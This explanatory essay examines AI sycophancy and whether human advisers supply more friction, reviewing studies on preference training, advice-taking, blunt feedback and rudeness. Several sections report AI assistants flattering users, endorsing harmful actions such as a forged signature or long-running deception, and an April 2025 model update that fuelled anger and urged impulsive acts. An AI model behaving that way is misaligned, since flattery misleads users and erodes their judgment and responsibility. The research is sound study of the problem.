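# Friction and unpredictability in advice, and what they mean for the design of AI assistants

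## What are friction and unpredictability in advice, and why might AI assistants lack them?

Friends, doctors and managers can be blunt when they give advice. They can also say the unexpected, contradict one another, and change their tone from one day to the next. AI assistants, programs such as ChatGPT and Claude that converse in ordinary language, tend to be agreeable, polite and much the same for everybody. *Friction* is anything in an exchange of advice that makes it less easy or pleasant for the person advised, chiefly disagreement and bluntness. Some researchers think friction is good for people and that assistants should supply some of it; the opposing view is that little of it is worth keeping. This matters in practice because people already ask these programs for help with personal decisions. According to Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), which covers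 about 639,000 conversations with the company's assistant Claude, roughly 6% of users' conversations sought advice on what to do in their own lives, and 26% of those concerned work and career.

### Five traits in one conversation

Suppose an accountant plans to resign on Friday without another job and asks three advisers about it. A frank friend tells her that the plan is foolish and that her savings will last two months. A polite friend sympathizes about the unbearable office and asks whether it might be easier to look for a new job while she is still being paid. A chatbot replies that her feelings make sense and that putting herself first takes courage, then offers to draft the letter. Anthropic uses almost the same case to show what its assistant should avoid, which is agreeing that quitting tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call".

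Both friends disagree with the accountant. *Disagreement* means that an adviser says something against the person's view or plan, whatever the tone. Only the frank friend is blunt, since *bluntness* means stating criticism or disagreement without softening it.

*Surprise* occurs when the advice, or who gives it, goes against what the listener expected, so it depends on the listener as well as the adviser. A verdict from a friend who is frank about everything may not be surprising at all, while doubt from someone who always approves would be very surprising.

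Two further traits concern differences between answers. *Variety* is how much advisers differ on the same question, and the accountant gets plenty of it by asking three advisers. *Unpredictability* is how much one adviser's answers change from one occasion to another for no reason the person asking can see. For example, the frank friend might call the plan foolish on Monday after a bad night and splendid on Thursday, though nothing about the plan has changed.

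These traits often occur together, but an adviser can have one without another. The polite friend disagrees gently. A third friend could agree rudely, telling the accountant that only a coward would have stayed so long. An adviser can also agree without warmth. Stanford University (2026) describes a test in which a user asked whether it was wrong to have deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model answered that the actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship. The assistants in that research agreed in neutral, academic-sounding prose and rarely wrote that a user was right, which may be one reason users did not notice the agreement.

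The distinction matters for interpreting evidence. If the accountant changes her mind after talking to the frank friend, the cause could be the fact about her savings, the sting of the word "foolish", or the shock of hearing it from that person. An experiment that compares a frank adviser with a flattering one changes several of these at once, so it cannot show which one had the effect. The distinction also matters for design, because a developer can adjust how readily an assistant disagrees separately from how rude it is.

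### Why assistants come out agreeable and uniform

Researchers call the chatbot's failing *sycophancy*, an AI system's tendency to affirm or flatter users more than the case warrants. The usual explanation is the way developers train these systems. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns from examples of requests paired with good answers. In preference training, people compare alternative answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they preferred. People like to hear that they are right, and their choices partly reflect that.

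Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this turns into a more sycophantic model (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best-known form of preference training). From the raters' comparisons, the developer builds a reward function, which gives each answer *y* a score *r*(*y*). In the idealised case, training then changes the probability of each answer from its old value P₀(*y*) to a new one in proportion to

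P₀(*y*) × e^(β·*r*(*y*)),

where β stands for how hard the training pushes. Agreement with a false belief becomes more common exactly when the average of e^(β·*r*) is higher among the agreeing answers than among the correcting ones. For light training that reduces to a plainer condition, that agreeing answers score higher on average.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model endorses a user's mistaken claim 30% of the time and that endorsements score one point higher than corrections. With β = 1, the share of endorsements rises to 0.3e / (0.3e + 0.7), or about 54%, and with β = 2 it reaches 76%. If the model had endorsed the claim only 1% of the time, the share would stay below 3% at β = 1, so a model that rarely endorses the claim before training is partly protected. This kind of training amplifies a leaning already present in the answers and the ratings. In their computational experiments,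 Shapira and colleagues found that rewards favouring agreement were common and that the models' behaviour shifted accordingly.

Something similar happened in public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the change to the combined effect of several adjustments, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update because of those users' response, and began to withdraw it three days later.

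Ratings are probably not the whole cause, though. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three small models whose developers had published the intermediate versions. One of their tests is the closest to the accountant's question because it consists largely of requests for advice and moral dilemmas. Sycophancy scores on that test were between 41% and 53% after pretraining and between 75% and 84% after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then changed the scores by at most four percentage points, and lowered them in two of the three models. Emotional validation and the avoidance of direct guidance rose sharply at fine-tuning on the same test, while the models already tended to accept the user's premise after pretraining. If this pattern holds more widely, assistants lose their bluntness and their readiness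 to disagree at different points in training and for different reasons.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the raters' preference for agreement may still have come in through the fine-tuning examples. Larger models wrote a sizable part of these examples, and those models had themselves gone through preference training.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split when it tested 13 versions of open models on factual multiple-choice questions. Every pretrained model already leaned towards an answer that someone in the prompt had claimed was correct. Abandoning a correct answer when the user said it did not seem right was largely absent in the pretrained models, but appeared in every version that had gone through later training. Multiple-choice questions differ considerably from personal advice, so this is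 indirect evidence about the accountant's chatbot. Still, a developer who corrected only the ratings would probably leave a fair amount of sycophancy in place.

Uniformity has a simpler origin, which is that all users of a popular assistant get one model with one trained manner, whereas a person who asks five friends meets five temperaments. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in the spring of 2025, and OpenAI acknowledges in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that for so many people "a single default can't capture every preference". Users can ask for a different manner through standing instructions. Assistants are also not wholly predictable, because a model draws each reply from a range of likely ones, so its wording varies between attempts. OpenAI did not announce the April 2025 update in advance, and users found that the assistant had changed for no reason they could see. This was unpredictability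 in the strict sense, but it is hard to see how it helped anyone.

### The case for friction, and the case for letting it go

The argument for disagreeable machines is older than that episode. In *Antagonistic AI*, Cai, Arawjo and Glassman (2024) complained that developers had come to equate a good assistant with a servile one, and proposed exploring systems that are instead disagreeable, rude, interrupting or confrontational. They suggested that such systems might force users to face their assumptions, make them more resilient to criticism they will meet elsewhere, strengthen their ideas, or offer catharsis. Much of their reasoning relied on analogies with practices people already value, such as exposure therapy and some firms' use of a devil's advocate to attack a plan.

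The evidence for this was suggestive at best. The three researchers instructed existing models to behave badly and noted their own reactions. One had described a personal difficulty to GPT-4 without such instructions, and its sympathy and list of suggestions kept the researcher typing but brought no relief. A model instructed to behave badly replied flippantly that there were better things to do, and the researcher put the phone down and went to do them. Another researcher kept using Debbie Downer, a program that harshly criticises every idea it receives, to brainstorm at work.

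The researchers then held a two-hour speculative design workshop, in which 17 people from university mailing lists and the researchers' own circles imagined antagonistic products that might help someone. One team invented a program that rudely intervenes when its user is about to overspend on takeaway food. Cai and colleagues did not measure whether anyone became more resilient or made better decisions, and they say they did not set out to present "rigorous empirical studies of efficacy". In their trials, a model also called quitting smoking a stupid idea. They attach conditions to any real use, beginning with the user's consent.

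Cai and colleagues also use "antagonistic" broadly. Debbie Downer disagrees and is blunt, but it is entirely predictable, so it can hardly surprise anyone after the first day. They also contemplate systems that swing between hostility and cooperation to keep the user uncertain. If one kind of system proved beneficial, we could infer almost nothing about the other.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that AI assistants affirm what users have done more often than people do, and that a single conversation with a sycophantic system left participants less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. They preregistered the three experiments behind the second finding. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* explains that this means fixing the design and analysis, posting the plan before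 seeing any outcomes, and reporting every planned analysis. Myra Cheng, who led the work, told Stanford University that AI "makes it really easy to avoid friction with other people", and that such friction can be productive.

The social psychologist Anat Perry took up the point in a two-page commentary in the same issue of *Science*, *In defense of social friction* (2026). Perry argues that sycophantic AI distorts people's social judgments and behaviour and, as the title suggests, that social friction is worth defending. In an interview for Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, Perry added that the flattery is subtle and feels good, which would make it hard for users to guard against.

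The experiments support Perry's point about agreement. They compare systems that affirm too much with systems that tell users where they went wrong, so they provide evidence about disagreement but little about bluntness, surprise or unpredictability. Other writers make claims that go beyond this evidence. In an essay for the Kroc Institute, Lena Slachmuijlder objects that AI companions offer "presence without unpredictability", which seems to imply that unpredictability itself helps teach people to handle conflict. That may be true, but the essay doesn't test it. *Against Frictionless AI* extends the objection to the loss of effort in general, arguing that removing struggle from work and relationships removes what makes people grow.

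Friction and unpredictability in human advice may also have little value. The friend who scoffs at the accountant's plan may be envious, tired, or ignorant of the market for accountants. Human judgment can be inconsistent or swayed by irrelevant things. Two psychiatrists who separately diagnosed the same 426 hospital patients agreed on the illness in only half of the cases. Across 682 real decisions, college admissions officers gave more weight to academic strengths when the sky was cloudy. A patient asking for a diagnosis gains nothing from such variation, and an adviser without moods would be an improvement. People who expect scorn may also not ask for advice at all. Anthropic found that some users told Claude they had turned to AI because they could not reach or afford a professional, and without a frictionless AI adviser these users may have no adviser.

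Someone who holds this view can still agree with Perry that the chatbot should not have applauded the resignation. They disagree about whether friction adds anything to correct advice. Cai and colleagues provide an unintended example. They asked GPT-4 to attack a draft of their paper as antagonistically as it could, and one of its main criticisms was the lack of empirical evidence for the supposed benefits. After some initial defensiveness, they revised the paper. The criticism was correct, and a kinder version might have served them equally well, or they might have skimmed past it. Similarly, a blunt warning that the accountant's savings will last two months would serve her better than a gentle one only if she would heed the blunt warning and shrug off the gentle one.

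Bluntness also hurts some of the people who receive it, and that harm has to be weighed against any benefit. Psychologists commonly express the size of a difference between two groups as an *effect size d*, which is the gap between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores). A *d* of about 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. A *d* of 0.1 in favour of blunt advice would be too small a benefit to justify hurting many people's feelings.

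## Do human advisers really push back more than AI assistants?

People tend to assume that human advisers provide friction, whether or not they want more of it from AI assistants. The best-known evidence comes from Cheng and colleagues. Before their experiments on conflict, they compared 11 models' answers to requests for advice with human answers, and found that the models agreed far more than the humans did. It is less clear how well this finding applies to friends, colleagues or doctors, because nearly all of the human answers came from Reddit, where strangers discuss one another's posts, mostly under pseudonyms.

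### What the figure of 49% measures

Cheng and colleagues used three datasets. The first contained 3,027 open-ended questions about personal matters, each with an answer from a person. The second contained 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum whose members vote on whether the writer of a post behaved badly. The researchers included only posts where the vote went against the writer. The third contained 6,560 sentences in which people described something potentially harmful they had done or might do, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto work for a university.

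For the personal questions, GPT-4o acted as judge and sorted every answer into one of four classes. An answer could explicitly endorse what the person had done or planned, explicitly decline to endorse it, endorse it implicitly (for example by helping with the plan and raising no objection), or stay neutral. The main measure uses only the explicit answers:

endorsement rate = endorsements / (endorsements + refusals to endorse).

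The human answers scored 39% and the models averaged 87%, a gap of 48 percentage points. The article's abstract reports that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". Taken literally, that would put the models at about 58% (39 × 1.49). But the models endorsed people's actions 2.2 times as often, or over 120% more, so the 49 makes sense only as percentage points. Cheng and colleagues do not show how they arrived at it, but it matches the average of the gaps for the questions (48), the Reddit posts (51) and the harmful sentences (47).

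Only the 48 figure compares models with people. On the r/AmITheAsshole posts, the models cleared the writer in 51% of cases. The human rate was 0%, but only because the researchers chose posts on which the voters blamed the writer. For the harmful sentences, the article gives the models' endorsement rate, 47%, but no human rate. These results still count against the models, since an assistant is wrong to approve of a forged signature whatever a person would have replied, but they don't measure how frank people are.

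The endorsement rate also leaves out most of the answers. In the tables of an earlier version of the paper, Cheng and colleagues set aside 68.5% of the human answers to the personal questions, and between 57% and 86% of each model's, because GPT-4o found no explicit verdict in them. Across all the answers, including those set aside, people challenged the asker in 19% of cases and the models in 2% to 7%. People explicitly endorsed the asker in 12% of cases and the models in 11% to 40%. People therefore disagreed several times as often as the models, but about four in five human answers contained no explicit disagreement. The tests ran from March to August 2025, and newer models may score differently.

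### The trouble with Reddit

Some of the human answers were also blunt. One person wrote in about a flirtation with a younger colleague, and the human reply included "You're not just selfish. You're deluded." Claude's reply to the same message praised that person's integrity.

These answers may not be typical of human advice. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, object that the norm on Reddit is to argue. The sample gives their objection some support, since 2,988 of the 3,027 human answers came from Reddit forums and only 39 from professional advice columnists. The human answer to each Reddit question was the comment that readers had rated highest. Unlike a friend's advice, such a comment comes from someone who volunteered to judge a stranger and had no friendship to lose, and it was selected because an audience preferred it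 to the alternatives.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that r/AmITheAsshole may reflect the norms of a particular population, but they report that their result on those posts held up when they used the judgments of online crowdworkers as the baseline. This helps address the concern that Reddit users have unusual moral standards. It does less to address the concern about frankness, because a crowdworker who tells a researcher that somebody behaved badly does not have to tell the person concerned. The original comparison is fair for someone choosing between ChatGPT and Reddit, but it may be quite misleading for the accountant, who would otherwise have talked only to her friends.

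### The same conversation with a stranger

Maier and colleagues tried to compare human and AI advisers on the same task. They recruited 600 participants online and kept 572, of whom 423 made a decision and the rest served as advisers. Each decider entered a lottery for £97 and chose how much of the prize to keep and how much to give to the Against Malaria Foundation. The researchers told them that the money was real and that they would carry out any winner's split. One group discussed the decision in a live text chat with GPT-5.5, another did so with a fellow participant, and a third had no adviser. Those with an adviser first stated a provisional amount. The experiment involved no deception, so everyone knew which kind of adviser to expect.

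The researchers then classified the chats using the instructions Cheng and colleagues wrote for their judge, adapted to whole conversations. GPT-5.5 explicitly or implicitly affirmed what the advisee was doing in 87% of chats, compared with 47% for human advisers. This suggests that the difference between people and models is not just a product of Reddit. But human advisers challenged the advisee in only 3% of chats (four or five out of 150), and the model never did.

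| Adviser | Subject | Share that challenged the person |
|---|---|---|
| People, nearly all on Reddit (Cheng and colleagues) | Personal questions | 19% |
| 11 models (Cheng and colleagues) | The same questions | 2–7% |
| Strangers in live chat (Maier and colleagues) | Splitting £97 with a charity | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 in live chat (Maier and colleagues) | The same decision | 0% |

The human advisers affirmed in 47% of chats and objected in 3%, so they did neither in the remaining half. Many of them did not say much. They wrote an average of 64.5 words per conversation, while the model wrote 525, and they were less likely to share facts about the charity, name a split they thought good, or give reasons for it. In this experiment, the human advisers differed from the agreeable model mostly in being less forthcoming. I would not call that friction, or at least not a kind anybody has proposed building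 into an assistant.

The 87% and 47% figures also call for some caution because they include implicit affirmation. When two annotators sorted a sample of answers into all four classes for Cheng and colleagues, they agreed on only 49%, and most disagreements were over whether an answer was implicit affirmation or neutral. They agreed on 84% when the choice was between explicit endorsement and explicit refusal. The low rates of outright challenge are therefore probably more reliable than the gap in affirmation.

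Another result suggests that the model and the human advisers agreed with people for different reasons. When the researchers gave GPT-5.5 the donation decision directly, outside any conversation, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In the chats where it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Maier and colleagues conclude that the model accommodated the user's perspective, whereas the human advisers tended to resemble the people they advised because both came from the same population. A person who suggests giving about a third of the prize may well mean it. If GPT-5.5 had recommended in conversation what it chose when asked directly, it would have disagreed with a great many users.

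Participants nevertheless rated the model's advice higher in quality (*d* = 0.89) and more convincing (*d* = 0.91) than the human advisers' advice, and judged the model more trustworthy (*d* = 0.92) and more rational (*d* = 0.98). They also noticed the agreement, giving the model 5.7 and the human advisers 4.8 on a seven-point scale of how far the adviser had sided with them and reassured them. Both scores were above the midpoint. Participants who perceived more agreement were less inclined to think the adviser had tried to manipulate them, whether the adviser was a person or a model.

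Average donations did not differ significantly between the groups. People gave £25.80 after talking to the model, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. Depending on which two groups are compared, the data were between 2.4 and 5.9 times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one, which is weak to moderate support for no effect. A modest effect remains possible, particularly between the model and no advice. Because hardly any adviser objected to anything, the experiment did not test the effect of objections, which Cheng and colleagues did test in their experiments on conflict.

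This setting may understate how frank human advisers are. Dividing a windfall with a charity has no wrong answer, so a stranger has little to object to. A plan to resign without savings might have drawn more resistance. The advisers were also ordinary paid participants with no special knowledge and no stake in the outcome. Only 64% of the people they advised believed they were talking to a human, though the main results were the same among those who did. On the other hand, the researchers had told the advisers that their conversations were completely anonymous, which should have made objecting easier.

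### Why people hold back

Human advisers often lean towards what the listener already thinks. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Do we advise as one likes?*, with 346 young adults in China who advised a partner on property prices. For each of 66 properties, participants saw a photograph and a price that was 20% too high or too low. They advised whether the real price was higher or lower and how much to stake on it. They then went through the same properties again, this time seeing the partner's own opinion in most cases. The partner was fictitious, and the researchers programmed half of the opinions shown to contradict the participant's earlier advice.

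Participants moved towards the partner's view, including when it was wrong and when they had started out more confident than the partner. In the first study, they had a motive to please the partner because they believed their bonus depended on the partner's rating of them. In the second, Luo and colleagues paid participants for accuracy instead, and they still shifted towards wrong opinions as well as right ones.

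Some of this could be ordinary learning. The participants were not property experts, a partner's opinion is evidence, and they moved more readily towards correct opinions than incorrect ones. To separate learning from politeness, Luo and colleagues added a third round in which participants advised either the same partner or a new one, without seeing any opinions. Someone who had been persuaded should give a new partner the same advice. But participants with a new partner dropped more of their earlier concessions than those who stayed with the old one, so at least part of the agreement was politeness.

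In the third study the partner accepted or rejected each piece of advice, and Luo and colleagues modelled what the advisers learned from this. Let *Q* be the value that an adviser attaches to agreeing with the partner. After each piece of agreeing advice it changes according to

*Q*(new) = *Q*(old) + α × (*R* − *Q*(old)),

where *R* is 1 if the partner accepts the advice and 0 if the partner rejects it, and α is the speed of learning. A parallel equation covers disagreeing advice. The model that fitted best had a separate α for each combination of advice and response. Advisers learned more from acceptance when they had agreed than when they had disagreed, and less from rejection when they had agreed than when they had disagreed. They therefore clung to agreement even with a partner who preferred to be contradicted. The adjustment to such partners was slight, and only 67 of the 111 participants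 shifted in the expected direction.

This explanation is close to the previous section's account of sycophancy, except that the reward for agreeing is a partner's acceptance rather than a rater's preference. If both are right, agreeable assistants learned the habit from people who already had it, and the models in Cheng and colleagues' comparison show it more strongly than people do.

People also keep quiet when they have almost nothing to lose by speaking frankly. In *“Just Letting You Know…” Underestimating Others’ Desire for Constructive Feedback*, Abi-Esber, Abel and colleagues (2022) sent researchers onto a university campus with red marker, chocolate or lipstick smeared on their faces. Each researcher chatted briefly with passers-by and gave them a survey. Four of the 155 people who later said they had noticed the mark (2.6%) had mentioned it. Asked why they had said nothing, 40% gave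 reasons to do with the researcher, mainly not wanting to embarrass her, and 37% gave reasons to do with themselves, such as not wanting to seem rude. Only 3% of the comments mentioned that speaking up might have helped.

Abi-Esber and colleagues think this last omission explains a good deal. In their experiments, people who imagined giving feedback underestimated how much the other person would want it. An earlier study by Abi-Esber, Abel and colleagues (2020) found a medium-sized gap (*d* = 0.49) across ten workplace scenarios, from food in someone's teeth to rude emails. According to Behavioral Scientist's *Give More Feedback*, the gap was larger in more consequential situations, so people may most underestimate the wish for feedback where it would be most useful. Saying that one wants criticism does not prove that criticism helps, and the next section takes up that question.

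The campus result fits earlier research on withholding bad news, which Abi-Esber and colleagues trace to work by Rosen and Tesser in the early 1970s. People worry that the news will upset the recipient and that the recipient will associate them with it. Managers tend to avoid giving critical feedback, and when they have to give it, they make it more positive than it should be. In a 2013 survey by the consultancy Mercer, covering 53 countries, only 5% of employees believed that their managers gave candid and critical feedback on their performance.

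### Which human advisers supply friction

Anonymous critics on a public forum push back more than AI assistants do, and they are the only group for whom there is direct evidence in these studies. Anonymity alone is probably not enough, because the advisers in Maier and colleagues' chats rarely objected to anything. Reddit also has an audience, votes that select among the answers, and, in some forums, an explicit invitation to pass judgment. We cannot tell from these studies which of these makes the difference, or whether people's personal troubles simply gave the critics more to criticise.

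There is little evidence about experts. The 39 answers from professional columnists are too few to tell us much, and Cheng and colleagues give no separate figure for them. Managers are the closest to professional critics in this research, and they seem to hold back criticism even though they have the authority and the duty to give it. Doctors, lawyers and therapists may well be franker, since clients come to them for an independent opinion, but none of these studies measured this.

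Defenders of friction usually have close friends in mind as advisers, but the evidence about friends is indirect and not very encouraging. Abi-Esber and colleagues repeated their experiment with friends, roommates and romantic partners who gave each other feedback in person or by video, and the givers still underestimated how much the other person wanted it. Luo and colleagues' participants made more lasting concessions to a partner they were going to advise again, which suggests that a continuing relationship can make people less candid, although a partner in a laboratory game is very different from an old friend. Friends do have one advantage over the other advisers discussed here, because they know the person. The frank friend could tell the accountant that her savings would last two months because the friend knew roughly what she had saved. None of these researchers counted how often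 real friends use such knowledge to object.

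## When does blunt feedback improve what people do?

Bluntness can help only if people take notice of what an adviser tells them, and they often take less notice than they should. To measure this, psychologists ask a participant to estimate some quantity, show the participant an adviser's estimate, and then ask for a final answer. The *weight of advice* is how far the participant moves towards the adviser, as a share of the distance between them:

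weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

A weight of 0 means that the participant ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that the participant adopted it outright.

### How much notice people take of advice

*Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) reports a study in which 30 students in Israel estimated the dates of historical events and earned a bonus for accuracy. One question was when the Suez Canal opened. Suppose a student guesses 1905, learns that another student said 1830, and settles on 1885. The weight of advice is the fraction of the distance toward the other student's answer that the student moved, which is (1885 − 1905) / (1830 − 1905) = 20/75, or about 0.27. This was also the average across the study.

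The canal opened in 1869, so the first guess was 36 years too late and the advice 39 years too early. Their midpoint, 1867.5, would have been almost exactly right. Because errors often cancel like this, researchers usually treat 0.5 as the sensible weight for advice when two people are about equally well informed. But 28 of the 30 students gave advice less weight than that on average. Yaniv's explanation is that people know the reasons for their own opinion and can only guess at the adviser's. If that is right, an adviser who gives reasons should do better than one who gives only a verdict, however forcefully.

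The students lost little accuracy by discounting the advice. Their average error fell from 56 years to 45 after they saw it. Yaniv estimated that the weights they gave the advice were about 0.17 too low, and calculated that raising them all by that amount would have reduced the error by only another 3% to 6%. Most of the benefit came from considering a second opinion at all, so an adviser may gain little by urging people to give the advice more weight.

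*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 346 results from 17,296 participants and found a higher average weight, 0.39. The average was 0.32 when the adviser's description suggested poor advice, 0.37 when it was neutral, and 0.48 when it suggested good advice. When the description was neutral, people moved further toward the advice on uncertain or subjective matters (0.55) than on questions with a definite answer (0.35). The results showed signs of publication bias, so the true averages may be somewhat lower.

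In a second study with 48 students, Yaniv varied how far the advice lay from each student's first estimate and grouped the students by how accurate those first estimates were. Multiplying the average distance by the average weight students gave the advice shows roughly how many years each group shifted its estimates.

| | Near advice | Intermediate advice | Far advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from first estimate | 24 years | 50 years | 94 years |
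| Weight given by better-informed students | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Weight given by less-informed students | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Approximate shift, better-informed | 8 years | 14 years | 16 years |
| Approximate shift, less-informed | 11 years | 27 years | 46 years |

The better-informed students gave distant advice about half the weight they gave near advice, but they still moved further towards it. In six experiments covering the whole range of distances, Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, likewise found that the absolute shift kept growing as the advice became more distant. People gave little weight to very distant advice. They also gave little weight to very near advice, because they tended to keep their estimate when the advice was close to it, but they became more confident in that estimate.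 An adviser who echoes the accountant may therefore leave her surer of her plan without telling her anything new.

These experiments barely involve tone. The advice was usually just a number on a screen, and in 111 of the 129 samples that Bailey and colleagues analysed, participants dealt with their advisers only through a computer. Researchers also usually record a weight of zero when someone moves away from the advice, so the measure would not distinguish a person who reacts against a harsh opinion from one who ignores it.

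### Why feedback sometimes makes people worse

Unlike advice, feedback tells people how well they have done, though a frank friend often gives both at once. Kluger and DeNisi (1996), in *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, combined 607 effects from experiments on whether feedback improves performance. On average, feedback had a small-to-medium positive effect (*d* = 0.41), but in more than a third of cases it lowered performance.

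The effects vary widely. If they followed a bell curve, an average of 0.41 with a third of them below zero would imply a standard deviation of nearly 1, more than twice the average. Some of the spread must be chance variation in small experiments, but the kind of feedback and the task probably matter more than whether people get any feedback. Later work has not narrowed the range much. A review by CEBMa, the Center for Evidence-Based Management, notes that several meta-analyses have found highly variable effects, although John Hattie's synthesis of 23 meta-analyses, mostly about education, gave a larger average of 0.73.

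Kluger and DeNisi argue that the effect of feedback depends on which of three levels it directs attention to, which are the details of how to do the task, the effort to do it well, and the self. Their analysis suggested that feedback becomes less effective as attention moves away from the task and towards the self. In *Feedback interventions* (1998), they attribute this to thinking about oneself, which uses up mental resources the task requires. Someone who has just been told she is careless may spend the next ten minutes wondering whether that is true instead of checking the column of figures that does not add up.

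By Kluger and DeNisi's reasoning, feedback should do more damage when it draws attention to the self than when it draws attention to the task, even if it is gently worded. "I do worry whether this is the right profession for you" should therefore do more damage than the blunter "These accounts are wrong, and the error is in March." Lavish praise of a person's talent could cause trouble for the same reason. The explanation is plausible, but much of the support comes from comparing experiments that differed in many ways besides the direction of attention, and Kluger and DeNisi describe the influence of the task itself as still poorly understood.

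Criticism can also work better than praise. In an experiment in *Effects of feedback sign and credibility on goal setting and task performance*, people who received negative feedback later performed better than people who received positive feedback. The more credible the negative feedback was, the higher the goals people set and the better they performed. The credibility of positive feedback made no significant difference to goals or performance. Perhaps people feel no need to check praise, but want to know whether criticism is right before doing the work it calls for.

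### What happens when the critic is harsh

*Negative effects of destructive criticism* (Baron, 1988) reports the best-known experiments on the subject. Baron gave 83 undergraduates either constructive or destructive criticism of their work. The constructive criticism was specific and considerate, and did not blame poor work on the student's own failings. The destructive criticism was vague and inconsiderate, and did blame the student. Students who received it reported more anger and tension, and said they would be more likely to resist the critic in a future disagreement.

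In a second study, with 106 undergraduates, those who received destructive criticism set themselves lower goals on two further tasks and had less confidence in their ability to do them than students who received constructive criticism or no feedback. Baron then asked 108 employees of a food-processing company to rate the importance of 14 possible causes of conflict at work. They rated poor use of criticism as more important than competition over resources or disputes over who was responsible for what.

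Baron's two kinds of criticism differed in at least three ways, however. The destructive kind was vaguer, ruder and more personal, and any of these differences could have caused the harm. Criticism that was rude but specific and about the work might have had quite different results. The comparison is a good argument against criticizing people the way a bad manager does, but it doesn't show which of these features a frank friend should avoid.

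Riskin, Erez and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Rudeness on Medical Team Performance*, came closer to testing rudeness by itself. They put 72 staff from neonatal intensive care units in four Israeli hospitals into 24 teams of one doctor and two nurses. The teams treated a mannequin representing a premature baby with a dangerous bowel disease, while a visiting American expert supposedly watched by webcam. In 13 teams, the staff heard the expert say that he was "not impressed with the quality of medicine in Israel" and, later, that medical staff like those he had seen there "wouldn't last a week" in his department. The other 11 teams heard neutral comments. The script deliberately avoided mentioning the teams' own performance, so the insults contained no feedback they could use.

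Three judges who did not know which teams had heard the insults then scored each person from 1 to 5. For diagnosis, the insulted teams averaged 2.65 and the others 3.18. For carrying out procedures, the averages were 2.77 and 3.26. Both gaps correspond to a *d* of about 0.7. One of the largest differences was in recognising that fluid was compressing the baby's heart, where the insulted teams averaged 2.15 and the others 3.18. The judges also thought members of the insulted teams shared less information and were less comfortable asking one another for help.

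Riskin and colleagues found that rudeness alone explained 10% of the variation in diagnosis and 11% in procedures, and even these figures are uncertain because the study had only 24 teams. In their discussion, they overstate this result by writing that rudeness explained 52% of the variation in diagnosis. That figure comes from a statistical model that also includes information-sharing and help-seeking, which vary between teams for many reasons.

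*Rudeness and Medical Team Performance* (2017), a later trial with 39 teams, found similar results. The rude remarks came from the baby's mother and again had nothing to do with the team's work. Teams exposed to rudeness had an average teamwork score of 4.04, compared with 4.43 for control teams, according to gutsandgrowth's *How Rudeness Affects Performance in Medicine (and probably elsewhere)*. Training intended to stop staff from being distracted by rudeness prevented most of the harm, while a narrative exercise after the event made no significant difference. This fits the explanation that rudeness does harm by distracting people, since the exercise came after their performance had already suffered.

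### The angry coach

People who defend harshness usually have in mind somebody like a basketball coach who is angry about a real problem and wants the team to fix it, rather than somebody whose insults contain no information. For *Leadership in the Locker Room*, Staw, DeCelles and de Goey (2019) collected recordings of half-time talks from 304 games played by 23 high school and college teams in California. Raters scored each talk from 1 to 5 on how far the coach expressed unpleasant emotions such as anger, disgust, frustration and hostility. The average score was 1.88, so most coaches were milder than their reputation suggests. The outcome was the difference in points between the two teams in the second half.

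Teams tended to do better in the second half after more unpleasant half-time talks and worse after more pleasant ones, though both correlations were weak (0.14 and −0.26). After adjusting for the half-time score and the teams' records, Staw and colleagues found that performance rose with unpleasantness up to an estimated 4.11 on the five-point scale, then fell.

That number is hard to reconcile with the rest of their results. Let *x* be how much more unpleasant a talk was than the same coach's average. In their fitted model, the part of the second-half result that depends on unpleasantness is

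2.24*x* − 4.39*x*²,

which is highest at *x* = 2.24 / (2 × 4.39), or about 0.26. For a typical coach, that is a score of roughly 2.1. The curve they plot also peaks close to this value, and by one standard deviation above the average their estimated slope is already negative, though not significantly so. On this reading, the best talk was only a little sharper than the coach's usual one. The data are too noisy to fix the turning point with any confidence, but 4.11 should not be taken as the level of anger at which a coach ought to stop.

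The recordings also cannot show that the tone caused the results. Coaches may be angriest when players are performing below their ability, and those players might have improved anyway. Angry talks may also contain more instructions about what to change. Staw and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which 283 people with experience of school or college sport listened to 75 seconds of one of three talks by a single coach, imagined being on the team, and rated how hard the team would try in the second half. The average ratings were 4.20 after the mildest talk, 4.48 after the moderate one and 3.53 after the harshest. The drop from moderate to harsh was clear, but the rise from mild to moderate could easily have been chance. The harshest talk was only about one standard deviation above the average in the original recordings, or around 2.5 on the scale used for them, which again suggests that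 the limit is well below 4.11.

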